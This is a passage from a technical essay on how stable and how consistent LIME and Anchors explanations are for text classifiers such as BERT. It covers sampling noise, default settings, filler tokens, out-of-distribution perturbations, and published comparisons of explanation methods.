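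Mothilal and colleagues tested LIME on both properties, using 200 inputs from each of three tables of income and credit data. To measure necessity, they tried to flip the prediction by changing only one highly ranked feature. To measure sufficiency, they held that feature fixed and tried to flip the prediction by changing the others. On the German credit data, which has 20 features, none of LIME's top three features had a necessity above 50%. On both the German credit data and the income data, fixing a top feature hardly ever prevented a flip, so sufficiency was near zero. They conclude that LIME's top features are often neither necessary nor sufficient.

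Mothilal and colleagues used a much stricter test of sufficiency than Anchors does. Their test uses an algorithm to search for a change that flips the prediction, while Anchors makes random changes and tolerates a flip in 5% of them. Many valid anchors would also fail the stricter test, though the study didn't try any. It also used tables rather than text, and a single feature can hardly be sufficient when a model combines many.

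More recently, *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) combines sufficiency and necessity in one problem and tests the result on tables and images, not on text. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that an important feature should be proportionately necessary and sufficient. The rankings from LIME and SHAP sometimes broke this pattern on data for judging oil and gas prospects. The hypothesis is doubtful, because the five-word classifiers also break it. Their words have equal weights, but in one classifier every word is necessary and almost useless alone, while in the other any single word is sufficient, so no particular word is necessary.

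Sufficiency also depends on what fills the rest of the text. In one example from Watson and colleagues, a neural network trained on IMDB reviews correctly labelled the shortened sentence "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. Anchors needed six of the seven words, with a precision of 0.95. LENS started from a sentence of placeholders, which the network labelled positive, and restored words from the original. Restoring either "choose" or "even" alone was enough to make the label negative. The two results are compatible because Anchors leaves a random half of the unprotected words in place, and the network labelled some of those mixtures positive.

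## How far do settings and chance change the output?

Two runs of LIME or Anchors on the same text can give different explanations, because both methods draw their perturbations at random. So when a comparison uses only one run of each, like the one on the fake-news headlines, any disagreement may come from chance rather than from a difference between the methods.

LIME estimates its weights more precisely with more perturbations, which take more computing time. But the kernel width (the bandwidth $\nu$ from earlier) and the precision threshold in Anchors change what the methods estimate, so more computing won't make LIME's results at two different kernel widths agree.

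These are the defaults in the LIME package and in Alibi, as Seldon documents it.

| Setting | Default | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| LIME: perturbations | 5,000 | less noise, more time |
| LIME: kernel width | 25 (0.25 in the formula) | fragments of the text count for more |
| LIME: words shown | 10 | longer list, refitted weights |
| LIME: random seed | none | – |
| Anchors: precision threshold | 0.95 | longer anchors |
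| Anchors: accepted risk $\delta$ | 0.1 | less time, more rules pass by luck |
| Anchors: tolerance between candidates ("tau" in the software) | 0.15 | less time, looser choice of words |
| Anchors: beam size | 1 | wider search, more time |
| Anchors: batch size | 100 | more evidence at each step, more time |
| Anchors: random seed | 0 | – |

LIME doesn't fix a random seed, so its weights change a little with every run. Alibi fixes its seed, so a script that builds a new explainer each time will keep returning the same anchor. Another seed might give a different anchor, so this repetition isn't evidence of stability.

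### How many perturbations does LIME need?

The noise in a LIME weight depends on the number of perturbations $n$ and on $s$, the typical error the surrogate makes on a single perturbation. For a long text at the default kernel width, a rough calculation puts the standard deviation of a weight across seeds at

$$\frac{2.9\,s}{\sqrt n}$$

Suppose $s$ is 0.2, and two words have true weights of 0.030 and 0.025.

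| Perturbations | Noise in each weight | Chance that LIME ranks the two words the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 42% |
| 5,000 | 0.008 | 33% |
| 50,000 | 0.003 | 8% |

In every row, the noise is too small to matter for a word with a weight of 0.30. It matters for words with small, similar weights, which are more common in long texts because roughly the same total change in probability is spread over more words.

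This may be why Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, found LIME's default of 5,000 perturbations inadequate. The classifier they were explaining assigned cancer types to pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens, and LIME's explanations changed from run to run. After rerunning LIME on hundreds of reports, they judged that about 50,000 perturbations was close to the minimum for repeatable results. That raised the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes, and they switched to a gradient-based method that took one or two seconds.

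Their classifier was a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of neighbouring words, rather than a transformer. They also asked LIME for the top 40 words, which is a lot to keep stable, and they don't say how similar two runs had to be to count as repeatable. The figure of 50,000 is a useful warning about long texts, but it doesn't apply directly to BERT, whose original version accepts at most 512 tokens.

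Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, tested LIME on DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa. They varied the number of perturbations from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each explanation with one made from 5,000. The average similarity was 82% on short tweets, 84% on descriptions of symptoms and 71.5% on IMDB film reviews. On the film reviews, small changes in the number made a large difference below about 4,000 perturbations. Each run also drew new perturbations, so some of the differences between explanations are due to chance, and even two runs with 5,000 each would not have matched perfectly.

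They also reran LIME on the same text with the same number of perturbations and recorded what share of the top words stayed at the top.

| Texts | Average tokens | Perturbations | Top words compared | DistilBERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 11 | 1,500 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Symptoms | 29 | 2,500 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Film reviews | 230 | 4,500 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

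On the film reviews, about four of LIME's top five words stayed in the top five when it was rerun. That is a Jaccard similarity of roughly 0.7 between runs, so a score of 0.7 between LIME and another method on such texts would not be evidence that the two disagree. The rows aren't strictly comparable because the number of perturbations and the length of the list vary along with the texts. Burger and colleagues used ELI5's version of LIME, so the original package may be somewhat more or less stable.

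The choice of similarity measure also affects how stable LIME's explanations appear. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compares LIME's word lists before and after two small edits to a description of heartburn. The two lists scored 0.72 on Jaccard similarity, 0.50 on a measure based on how far each word had moved, and 0.10 on one that counts the positions where the lists differ. Under that last measure, attacks on DistilBERT's explanations counted as successful in 95% to 100% of cases, mostly because LIME's own sampling noise changed the lists enough to qualify.

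They prefer rank-biased overlap, which compares the top word, then the top two, then the top three and so on, giving less weight to differences further down the list. It works for comparing two LIME lists but is a poor fit for Anchors, because an anchor is an unranked set of words. Jaccard similarity remains the practical choice for comparisons with Anchors, as long as LIME's agreement with itself is measured the same way.

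### Kernel width and the length of the list

A narrow kernel makes LIME noisier because fewer perturbations carry much weight. For the same surrogate error, the factor of 2.9 in the formula above rises to about 4.7 at a width of 0.1, so LIME needs 2.7 times as many perturbations to reach the same precision. Widening the kernel beyond the default helps little, because that factor never falls below about 2.4. However, a narrow kernel may reduce the surrogate error if the classifier is closer to linear near the original text.

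*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) describes an extreme case from image classification, in which two LIME runs with different seeds had a Jaccard similarity below 0.4 even with 16,384 perturbations. Tan, Tian and Li trace the instability to tiny proximity weights. In the formula they analyse, an image that has lost just one of its 20 regions has a weight of about 0.0000001. The penalty on large coefficients then dominates the regression and pushes every coefficient towards zero, so their order is mostly noise. This shouldn't be a serious problem for text at the default settings, because a perturbation with half its words missing still has a weight of 0.50, but making the kernel much narrower could cause it.

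*OptiLIME* (2020) found, on data other than text, that widening the kernel made LIME more stable but made the surrogate fit the classifier less well. A very stable explanation can therefore precisely describe how the classifier treats fragments that hardly resemble the original text.

*BayLIME* (2020) found no effective way to choose the width, and *Green LIME* (2025) still lists width and sample size among the questions under discussion. More perturbations can't settle the sign of the weight for a word like "came" in Mardaoui and Garreau's example, because the weight is negative at one width and positive at the other, and more perturbations would only make each estimate more precise.

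The number of words shown has a smaller effect. Words near the cut-off appear in some runs and not others, while those at the top of the list usually stay the same. But going from six words to seven also makes the package select words by a different method, so words other than the seventh can change too.

### What the settings do in Anchors

The precision threshold has the most direct effect on an anchor. Take the invented classifier from earlier, which labels a review positive if it contains at least six of ten positive words.

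| Precision threshold | Length of the shortest anchor | Its precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.77 |
| 0.85 | 4 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 1.00 |

The classifier and the review are the same in every row. LIME's weights don't depend on this threshold, so changing the threshold alone can change the overlap between the two methods. The threshold also determines how often a word has to be repeated before it drops out of the anchor.

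The accepted risk $\delta$ and the batch size control how much evidence a rule needs. Under the simplified bound described earlier, lowering $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the number of perturbations needed to confirm a rule. This mostly matters for rules close to the threshold.

Suppose a rule has a true precision of 0.93 and should fail. With Alibi's stopping tolerance, a rule can pass if 96 of its first 100 perturbations keep the label, and this rule would pass that way in about one run in six. In most other runs the search would reject it and add another word, so the same text would get a shorter or longer anchor depending on the seed. With a batch of 1,000, the rule would pass less than 1% of the time.

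The default tolerance of 0.15 between candidates is wide. For the six-of-ten classifier, a rule containing one positive word has a precision of 0.50, and one containing an irrelevant word has 0.38. This gap of 0.12 is within the tolerance, so the search can pick the irrelevant word without breaking its guarantee. This may be one way that words that don't affect the model's output, such as "indie" in the test by Lopardo and colleagues, get into anchors. With Alibi's default beam size of 1, the search can't undo such a choice.

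### Why confident predictions get arbitrary anchors

A very confident prediction can have many valid anchors, but the search returns only one. A made-up classifier shows how arbitrary the choice can be. It gives a review 3 points for "wonderful" and 1 point for each of six milder words of praise. The review in this example contains all seven words, so it scores 9. The classifier labels a review positive if its score reaches a minimum, and the table below compares minimums of 2 and 4. The review clears the minimum of 2 by a wider margin.

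| Points needed | Precision of "wonderful" | Precision of each milder word | Valid one-word anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 1 |

With a minimum of 4, "wonderful" is the only one-word anchor, but with a minimum of 2, any of the seven words is enough. The 0.02 advantage "wonderful" still has over the others is far inside the default tolerance. If the software picks one of the seven at random, it returns "wonderful" in about one run in seven. In the other runs, it returns a milder word, which is a valid anchor but leaves out the most influential word.

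This fits the tests by Lopardo and colleagues, where the logistic model's anchors on IMDB matched their theory's predicted words more closely for uncertain reviews (0.59) than for all positive ones (0.32). The results for their feed-forward neural networks follow much the same pattern.

| Network and reviews included | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, all positive | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
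| 3 layers, probability below 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 3 layers, probability below 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 10 layers, all positive | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 10 layers, probability below 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 10 layers, probability below 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 20 layers, all positive | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 20 layers, probability below 0.85 | – | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 20 layers, probability below 0.75 | – | – | 0.74 |

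Similarity is usually higher for uncertain predictions, most clearly on Yelp and IMDB, though for two of the networks on Yelp it is slightly lower below 0.75 than below 0.85. Some entries are missing, probably because no reviews were that uncertain, as well-trained networks are confident about most texts. Fine-tuned transformers are often confident too, so the arbitrary choice of anchors is probably common with them, though these experiments didn't include any transformers.

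The scores measure how well an anchor matches a prediction, not how well two runs match each other. A score of 0.32 could mean that the software returns a different anchor every time, or that it keeps returning the same unexpected one. Lopardo and colleagues make a convincing case for random selection, but they could have checked it directly by comparing the ten Anchors runs they did on each document.

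Other methods can also give unstable explanations for confident predictions. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on models trained on tables of income, credit and medical data. For one applicant whom a model confidently classified as a bad credit risk, two runs shared none of their top three features. The rankings changed considerably even when the usual measure of distance between two runs' SHAP values was small.

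### Separating noise from real disagreement

Hwang and colleagues treat disagreement within a method as something to measure separately from disagreement between methods. They run SHAP five times on each input, which gives ten pairs of explanations to compare. The same approach works for LIME and Anchors:

1. Keep the trained classifier, the text and all the settings fixed. Retraining the classifier would add another source of variation.
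2. Run each method with at least five different seeds, and set the seed explicitly in Alibi.
3. Compute the average Jaccard similarity between LIME's runs, and do the same for Anchors.
4. Compute the average similarity between every LIME run and every Anchors run, and compare it with the two averages from step 3.

For $R$ runs of one method, with word sets $E_1,\dots,E_R$, its self-agreement is

$$\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{a<b}J(E_a,E_b)$$

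*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures LIME's consistency on document images with the same kind of average, but uses a rank correlation instead of $J$. For a comparison with Anchors, LIME's list has to be as long as the anchor. If the anchors vary in length, their most common length is a reasonable choice of list length for measuring LIME's self-agreement. Empty anchors have to be counted separately.

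If both methods were equally likely to return any given set of words, their average similarity to each other would equal the self-agreement of each. The mean of the two self-agreements is therefore a natural benchmark, and only a shortfall below it counts as disagreement between the methods.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose five runs on the review about the slow start and the wonderful ending give these results.

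| Method | Words returned | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, top two | wonderful, not | 4 |
| LIME, top two | wonderful, slow | 1 |
| Anchors | not, bad | 3 |
| Anchors | not, wonderful | 2 |

Six of LIME's ten pairs are identical, and the other four share one word out of three, so LIME's self-agreement is (6 + 4/3)/10, or 0.73. For Anchors, four pairs are identical and six share one word out of three, which gives 0.60. The 25 comparisons between LIME and Anchors average 0.51.

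Most of the mismatch between LIME and Anchors would have appeared between repeated runs of a single method, since the shortfall from the benchmark of 0.67 is only 0.16. Running each method just once could suggest substantial disagreement, because LIME would most likely have returned "wonderful" and "not" and Anchors "not" and "bad", a similarity of 0.33. Two random pairs of words from the review's eleven distinct words have an average similarity of 0.13.

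Two more cases show why all three figures are needed. The scoring classifier's values follow from choosing at random among its seven valid anchors, and the last row is invented.

| Case | LIME with itself | Anchors with itself | LIME with Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-start review | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Scoring classifier, 2 points needed | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Another review | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.07 |

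In the last row, each method mostly picks the same words on every run, but the two methods pick different words from each other, so the difference is real. For the scoring classifier, LIME always puts "wonderful" first, while Anchors treats seven words as interchangeable. That is also a real difference between the methods, but the particular word in any one anchor is due to chance, so a choice such as "pleasant" doesn't call for an explanation. When the results from Anchors vary a lot between runs, it's better to list the anchors it returned and how often each one came up.

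Five runs give only rough figures, because the ten pairs of runs aren't independent (each run appears in four of them) and one odd run can noticeably shift the average. Tan and colleagues used ten seeds for LIME. The five runs are still useful together, since averaging the weights from five runs of 5,000 perturbations each is about as precise as one run of 25,000.

A difference that persists across repeated runs may still depend on the settings. Repeating the comparison with precision thresholds of 0.90 and 0.99, and with a narrower and a wider kernel, tests whether it does. A disagreement that disappears at a threshold of 0.90 is weak evidence about the classifier.

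For very short texts, running the classifier once on every possible version removes chance entirely. A text with twelve distinct words has 4,096 versions, fewer than LIME's default number of perturbations, and the eight-word Obama headline has only 256. Weighting each result by how often LIME would draw that version gives LIME's word weights without sampling noise. Anchors needs its own set of versions because it inserts "UNK" where LIME deletes words, but that set gives the exact precision of every possible rule.

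## Do altered sentences show how a transformer reads the original?

Running a classifier on every possible version of a text removes the randomness from LIME and Anchors, but both methods still depend on altered text. A LIME weight compares versions that contain a word with versions where it has been removed or replaced. An anchor's precision is also measured on versions with other words removed or replaced. With a transformer, the choice of replacement can change both the weight and the precision.

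### One sentence, four ways to remove a word

There are four ways to remove "not" from the sentence "The cast is not bad". LIME usually deletes the word, and Anchors is often set to replace it with "UNK". The word can also be replaced with BERT's mask token, a special blank used in the first stage of BERT's training, or with a substitute proposed by a language model.

| Method | Resulting text | Tokens | Position of "bad" |
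|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The cast is not bad | the, cast, is, not, bad | 5 |
| Deletion | The cast is bad | the, cast, is, bad | 4 |
| "UNK" | The cast is UNK bad | the, cast, is, un, ##k, bad | 6 |
| Mask token | The cast is (blank) bad | the, cast, is, mask token, bad | 5 |
| Language model | The cast is really bad | the, cast, is, really, bad | 5 |

Deleting "not" from "The cast is not bad" happens to produce a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Replacing "not" with a mask token leaves the meaning open, because "never" would fit the gap as well as "so". Replacing it with a language model's substitute also produces a fluent sentence, but the meaning depends on the substitute. If "bad" is removed instead, deletion leaves "The cast is not", which looks cut off, while a language model might substitute "good".

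Most perturbations remove far more than one word. Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment* shows a copy of a film review that reads "a visually flashy but UNK opaque UNK emotionally vapid UNK in UNK and mystification". In another copy, "UNK" replaces even the final full stop.

### "UNK" reaches BERT as ordinary text

By default, Seldon's Alibi code for Anchors writes "UNK" into the text without square brackets. Despite the name, this isn't BERT's special token for anything its vocabulary can't represent. Hugging Face's tokenizer recognizes that token only when it is written as "[UNK]", so it treats plain "UNK" like any other word.

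BERT's tokenizer converts letters to lower case by default, then splits each word by repeatedly taking the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of what remains. PaddleNLP, a library with its own version of this tokenizer, uses the special [UNK] token only if no entry fits or the word is too long. Its example splits "unaffable" into "un", "##aff" and "##able", so "un" is an entry. According to the guide *WordPiece tokenization*, the vocabulary is built up from single letters, which should cover the "k". "UNK" therefore most likely becomes "un" and "##k", or a single piece if the vocabulary contains "unk".

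Either way, BERT receives a rare word and no signal that something is missing. It may even have learned associations for "UNK", which can stand for the University of Nebraska at Kearney on Wikipedia, part of BERT's training text. If "UNK" takes up two tokens, it also shifts the rest of the sentence to the right, whereas deletion shifts it to the left.

Alibi also splits "isn't" into "is" and "n't" and rejoins them with a space, so even a copy with no words replaced can differ from the original.

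A user can avoid much of this by setting Alibi to replace words with BERT's mask token, "[MASK]", instead of "UNK". LIME's option for classifiers that depend on word order accepts the same filler. Using the same filler in both methods removes a source of disagreement unrelated to average effects or sufficiency.

### Why this matters less for word-count models

A word-count classifier gives every word in its dictionary a score and ignores everything else. Deleting "not" sets one count to zero. Replacing it with "UNK" has the same effect, because "unk" normally isn't in the dictionary. The other counts stay the same, although TF-IDF may rescale them. That is why the choice of filler did not affect the earlier tests on TF-IDF classifiers.

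With BERT, deleting "not" shifts "bad" to a new position and changes the vector for every remaining word. The effect of removing one word includes all these changes.

The filler may also be unusual for the model. In the first stage of BERT's training, the mask token replaced about one token in eight, but it normally never appeared during fine-tuning. Anchors would replace about half the words with it, making the sentence an out-of-distribution input, a text unlike those the model was trained on.

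### What is wrong with unfamiliar text?

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that when replacing words changes a particular trained model's output, the replacement is clearly the cause. They are not convinced by the usual objection that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information disappeared or because the text became strange. A model trained on such texts might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model from the one being explained.

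Hase and colleagues argue that explanations based on unfamiliar text don't convey the kind of information people expect. Someone who hears that a word was "important" assumes that the model learned from its training data to treat that word as evidence. But on unfamiliar text, the output depends partly on things the data didn't determine, such as the random numbers that training started from and the designer's choice of settings. They call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term borrowed from Jacovi and Goldberg.

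They illustrate this with a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Removing an input's only word leaves just the mask token, which never appeared in that training data. The following numbers are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "positive" for "fine" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probability of "positive" for the mask token | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Apparent effect of "fine" | +0.30 | −0.10 |

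The two models could have learned the same things about every word and still get opposite explanations for "fine". Each explanation correctly describes how its model's output changes when the sentence is altered, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the models had learned different things about "fine".

This is a good argument against reading LIME weights as a record of what a model learned. It is weaker against the narrower claim that the weights describe how the model's output responds to altered text. A company that receives many garbled messages might want that information.

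### Which replacement disturbs BERT least?

Hase and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa with ten seeds each on two datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to judge whether the first implies or contradicts the second. The researchers used different methods to remove a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured how far accuracy fell. Every method removed the same tokens, so they treated a larger fall as a sign that the input was less familiar to the model.

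They tested deleting the token, replacing it with the mask token, replacing its numbers with zeros, and averaging the predictions over substitutes from a language model. The fifth method, an "attention mask", leaves the word in place but stops the model from using it. This keeps every position fixed, but it requires more access than a text-only service would give.

The mask token and the attention mask did best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. Deletion scored up to 4.7 points lower than the attention mask for RoBERTa on SST-2. Averaging over substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Hase and colleagues didn't test the plain string "UNK".

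Averaging over perfect substitutes, each weighted by its true probability, should give the best possible guess from the words that remain. Accuracy probably fell with substitutes because the ones actually used were poor or pointed to the wrong label, which can happen even in natural sentences. Accuracy is therefore a weaker measure of how strange the altered sentences are for methods that add new words than for methods that only remove words.

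Hase and colleagues' preferred remedy is to train the model on altered text too. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on normal test data fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but accuracy on altered text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacement methods almost disappeared.

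In their tests on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, removing the best words found by a random search lowered an ordinary model's confidence by an average of 56 points. For models with the extra training, the average drop was only 32 points. An evaluation that relies on removing words can therefore make an explanation look better than it is when the resulting texts are unfamiliar to the model.

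Training on altered sentences produces a new classifier, so it can't explain one already in use. The altered copies also keep the original label, even when the change reverses the meaning. If "The cast is not bad" is labeled "positive", so is the copy without "not". A mask token in place of "not" can let the model learn that something is missing, but if the word is deleted, the model trains on "The cast is bad" as an example of praise.

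### Does the choice matter on average?

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, found that removing and masking words gave similar results when averaged over whole datasets. They kept only the words that people had marked as the reasons for a label, removed or masked the rest of each text, and measured how much the model's probability for that label changed. They tested BERT and Pythia, which processes text from left to right and wasn't trained to fill in blanks.

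The two ways of stripping the text produced changes in the same direction in 13 of 14 task versions for BERT and 12 of 14 for Pythia. The correlations between them were 0.94 for BERT and 0.83 for Pythia. These are high, but they appear to come from only six datasets, and two rankings of six datasets that differ by one swapped pair of neighbours have a correlation of 0.94.

The averages reveal little about individual explanations. If masking gives a word a higher weight than deletion in one review and a lower weight in the next, the differences can cancel out. Kamp and colleagues also kept one fixed set of words per text, while LIME and Anchors combine results from many sets. A useful test would be to run LIME twice on the same few hundred texts, once with deletion and once with the mask token, and compare the weights.

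Pythia has no mask token, and its tokenizer would have split a typed-out one into brackets and letters, so Kamp and colleagues added a new token represented by random numbers. Typing "UNK" into BERT's input causes much the same problem.

### Natural substitutes bring in new meaning

Alibi has an option to replace words with substitutes from a language model, which can avoid strange text, but each substitute gives the classifier new evidence. When "The cast is not bad" becomes "The cast is not good", the change in the output shows the effect of swapping "bad" for "good", not the effect of removing "bad".

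The results also depend on the language model that suggests substitutes, so two people who explain the same classifier with different language models may get different anchors without either making a mistake. A language model trained mostly on news might suggest substitutes that rarely occur in film reviews, which would bring back some of the unfamiliarity that the method was supposed to remove.

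Alibi's default settings, as documented by Seldon, make the substitutes less natural than they could be. For each gap, the software gives the language model's top 100 words an equal chance of being picked. It also fills all the gaps at once without checking that the new words fit together, so two neighbouring gaps could become "New Angeles". Filling them one at a time avoids this but takes much longer.

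To save time, the software also reuses patterns of missing words, so a batch of 100 perturbations has only ten patterns by default. If the label depends mostly on which words are missing, those 100 results provide less evidence than 100 different patterns would, and the bounds on an anchor's precision will look tighter than they should.

Alibi can instead replace words with similar ones of the same grammatical type. This option changes only nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and determiners. The spaCy library normally classes "not" as a particle, so "not" would stay in every perturbation. In a review that says "not bad", "bad" alone could then be a valid anchor for a positive label, because the classifier would never be tested without "not".

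### What LIME computes on a small attention model

The effect of the filler appears explicitly in a formula from Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*. They studied a classifier with a single layer of attention, the mechanism that transformers use to combine information from different tokens. Their model has several attention "heads" working in parallel and averages their outputs. With one head, it computes

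$$f(x)=W\sum_t \alpha_t v_t$$

Here $v_t$ is a list of numbers for the token at position $t$, $\alpha_t$ is that token's share of the attention, and $W$ turns the attention-weighted sum of the $v_t$ into a score, which is above zero for positive texts. The product $Wv_t$ is the token's contribution to the score, positive or negative, before it is weighted by $\alpha_t$.

For a long text with no repeated words and a wide bandwidth, the LIME weight of the word at position $t$ is roughly proportional to

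$$W\bigl(\alpha_t v_t-\alpha_{h,t}v_{h,t}\bigr)$$

The second term is the filler's push at that position times its share of the attention in a text made entirely of filler. The weight is therefore the word's contribution minus the filler's. In this invented example, the word stays the same and only the filler changes.

| Filler | Word's share × push | Filler's share × push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
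| Neutral | 0.10 × 4 = 0.40 | 0.05 × 0 = 0 | 0.40 |
| Looks negative to the model | 0.10 × 4 = 0.40 | 0.05 × (−4) = −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Looks positive to the model | 0.10 × 4 = 0.40 | 0.05 × 8 = 0.40 | 0 |

In the last row, LIME gives the word no weight even though the word clearly raises the score. Lopardo and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the replacement carefully.

Gradient methods have no filler. With respect to the token's own starting numbers, $e_t$, the gradient of the score is

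$$\nabla_{e_t}f=\alpha_t\left[W_v^{\top}W^{\top}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,W\Bigl(v_t-\sum_s\alpha_s v_s\Bigr)W_k^{\top}q\right]$$

The first part of the bracket is the change in the token's push. The second part is the change in its share of the attention, which matters more the further its push is from the average. ($W_v$ and $W_k$ are tables of learned weights, $d$ is the length of the lists that the attention step compares, and $q$ comes from the special marker in front of the text.)

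Both formulas include $W$, which raw attention shares leave out, so a token can get a lot of attention without affecting the prediction. In the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable", LIME and every gradient method ranked "questionable" as highly significant, while the attention shares ranked "popular" highest. Only LIME and one of the gradient methods showed that "questionable" counted against the positive label.

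The LIME formula matches the software's output fairly well on this small model. Across the test reviews, the distance between the predicted and actual weights averaged 0.81. For a review with 71 distinct words, like one in the paper, that would be an error of about 0.1 per word, compared with largest weights of around 1.

The small model's formula doesn't fully describe BERT. In the small model, a token's effect on the score, before attention weighting, depends only on the token and its position. Other words change how much attention the token gets, but they can't reverse its effect, so "bad" can't count as praise after "not". In BERT it can, because the vector for "bad" depends on the words around it, and the formula has no term for that.

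Lopardo and colleagues warn that approximation errors can build up from layer to layer. They assume that every word is one token and that LIME replaces words instead of deleting them, and they call the mismatch between whole words and subwords an open problem. They haven't yet derived formulas for Anchors. Their general result, that a LIME weight obtained with a filler depends on both the word and the filler, is the part most likely to hold for BERT. The exact formula shouldn't be used to predict BERT's weights.

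### Would a retrained classifier get the same explanation?

If a classifier's response to altered text depends partly on randomness in training, two equally accurate classifiers may have different explanations. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) tested this with BERT, RoBERTa and their smaller versions on four datasets. Each classifier had a second version that differed only in the random starting values of the layers on top of the pretrained model. A third version kept the trained classifier's lower layers but had random, untrained layers on top.

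The table shows the average Jaccard similarity, multiplied by 100, between the top quarter of tokens for each pair. Two random selections of that size would score about 14.

| Explanation method | Trained twins | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency (gradients) | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

For the gradient methods, explanations of an untrained classifier overlapped with those of the trained one nearly as much as its twin's did. Some overlap is expected, because the untrained classifier kept most of the trained network. KernelSHAP's explanations clearly distinguished the trained classifier from the untrained one. KernelSHAP is the method in the table most similar to LIME, since both fit a weighted linear model to perturbed inputs, but the study didn't include LIME or Anchors.

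KernelSHAP's score of 65 for the twins means that two ten-token lists would share about eight tokens. Some of the difference between the lists may come from KernelSHAP's own random sampling.

The study describes the twins as almost functionally equivalent because they gave the same label to the vast majority of test texts, but they can still respond differently to perturbed texts. If LIME's explanations of two such classifiers differ by more than sampling noise, the classifiers must respond differently to altered text, and both explanations may be accurate. Neither explanation shows what every well-trained classifier does with the text.

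Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 models per dataset, changing only the random seed. They kept only models with similar accuracy, and only texts that all of those models labelled the same way. They explained the models' outputs with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the tokens. This method uses no random sampling, so any variation came from the models. To measure stability, they correlated each model's explanation with the average of the others.

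The explanations were almost perfectly stable on an artificial task in which one class of sentences always contained "John" and the other "James". Shuffling the words made the explanations slightly less stable. Stability also differed between two real tasks, classifying paper abstracts as astrophysics or mathematics and classifying press articles as news or opinion. Loncour and colleagues suspect that the abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary explains the difference, though they acknowledge that the texts also differ in length and language.

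When a random word replaced "James", the only sign of the second class was the absence of "John", and stability for that class fell to around 0.7. Methods that highlight words in the text can't point to a missing one. If the classifier treats "UNK" like any other word, Anchors would return an empty rule for such a sentence, because replacing words with "UNK" can never add "John". The fake titles without anchors could be a similar case.

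## How much do explanation methods agree in larger tests on transformers?

Methods that score every word, as LIME does, usually have low agreement with one another on transformers, so LIME and Anchors aren't unusual in highlighting different words. The main studies of disagreement between methods left out Anchors, so they show how much mismatch is normal but not how often Anchors differs from LIME. *ProfileXAI* (2025) covers LIME, SHAP and Anchors, but it reports properties such as length and robustness, not how many features the explanations share, and its data include heart-disease records.

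### Five methods on medical abstracts

In the latest comparison, published in October 2026, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues explained decisions by DeBERTa-v3, a newer relative of BERT with about 400 million parameters (*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*). Without any training on the task, the model sorted medical abstracts into five categories by judging how well each abstract supported written descriptions of the categories.

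The researchers compared LIME and SHAP with three other methods. Occlusion replaces one token at a time with the mask token and records the change in the output. Input × Gradient multiplies the numbers that represent a token by the output's sensitivity to them. Attention × Gradient multiplies the token's share of the attention by the output's sensitivity to that share. For each pair of methods, the researchers computed the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of 20 tokens with the largest scores.

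| Category | LIME and SHAP | Average of all ten pairs | Share of the category classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 0.33 | 0.33 | 86% |
| Digestive diseases | 0.35 | 0.30 | 77% |
| Nervous system diseases | 0.20 | 0.24 | 75% |
| Cardiovascular diseases | 0.53 | 0.28 | 84% |
| General conditions | 0.14 | 0.17 | 6% |
| Mean | 0.31 | 0.27 | – |

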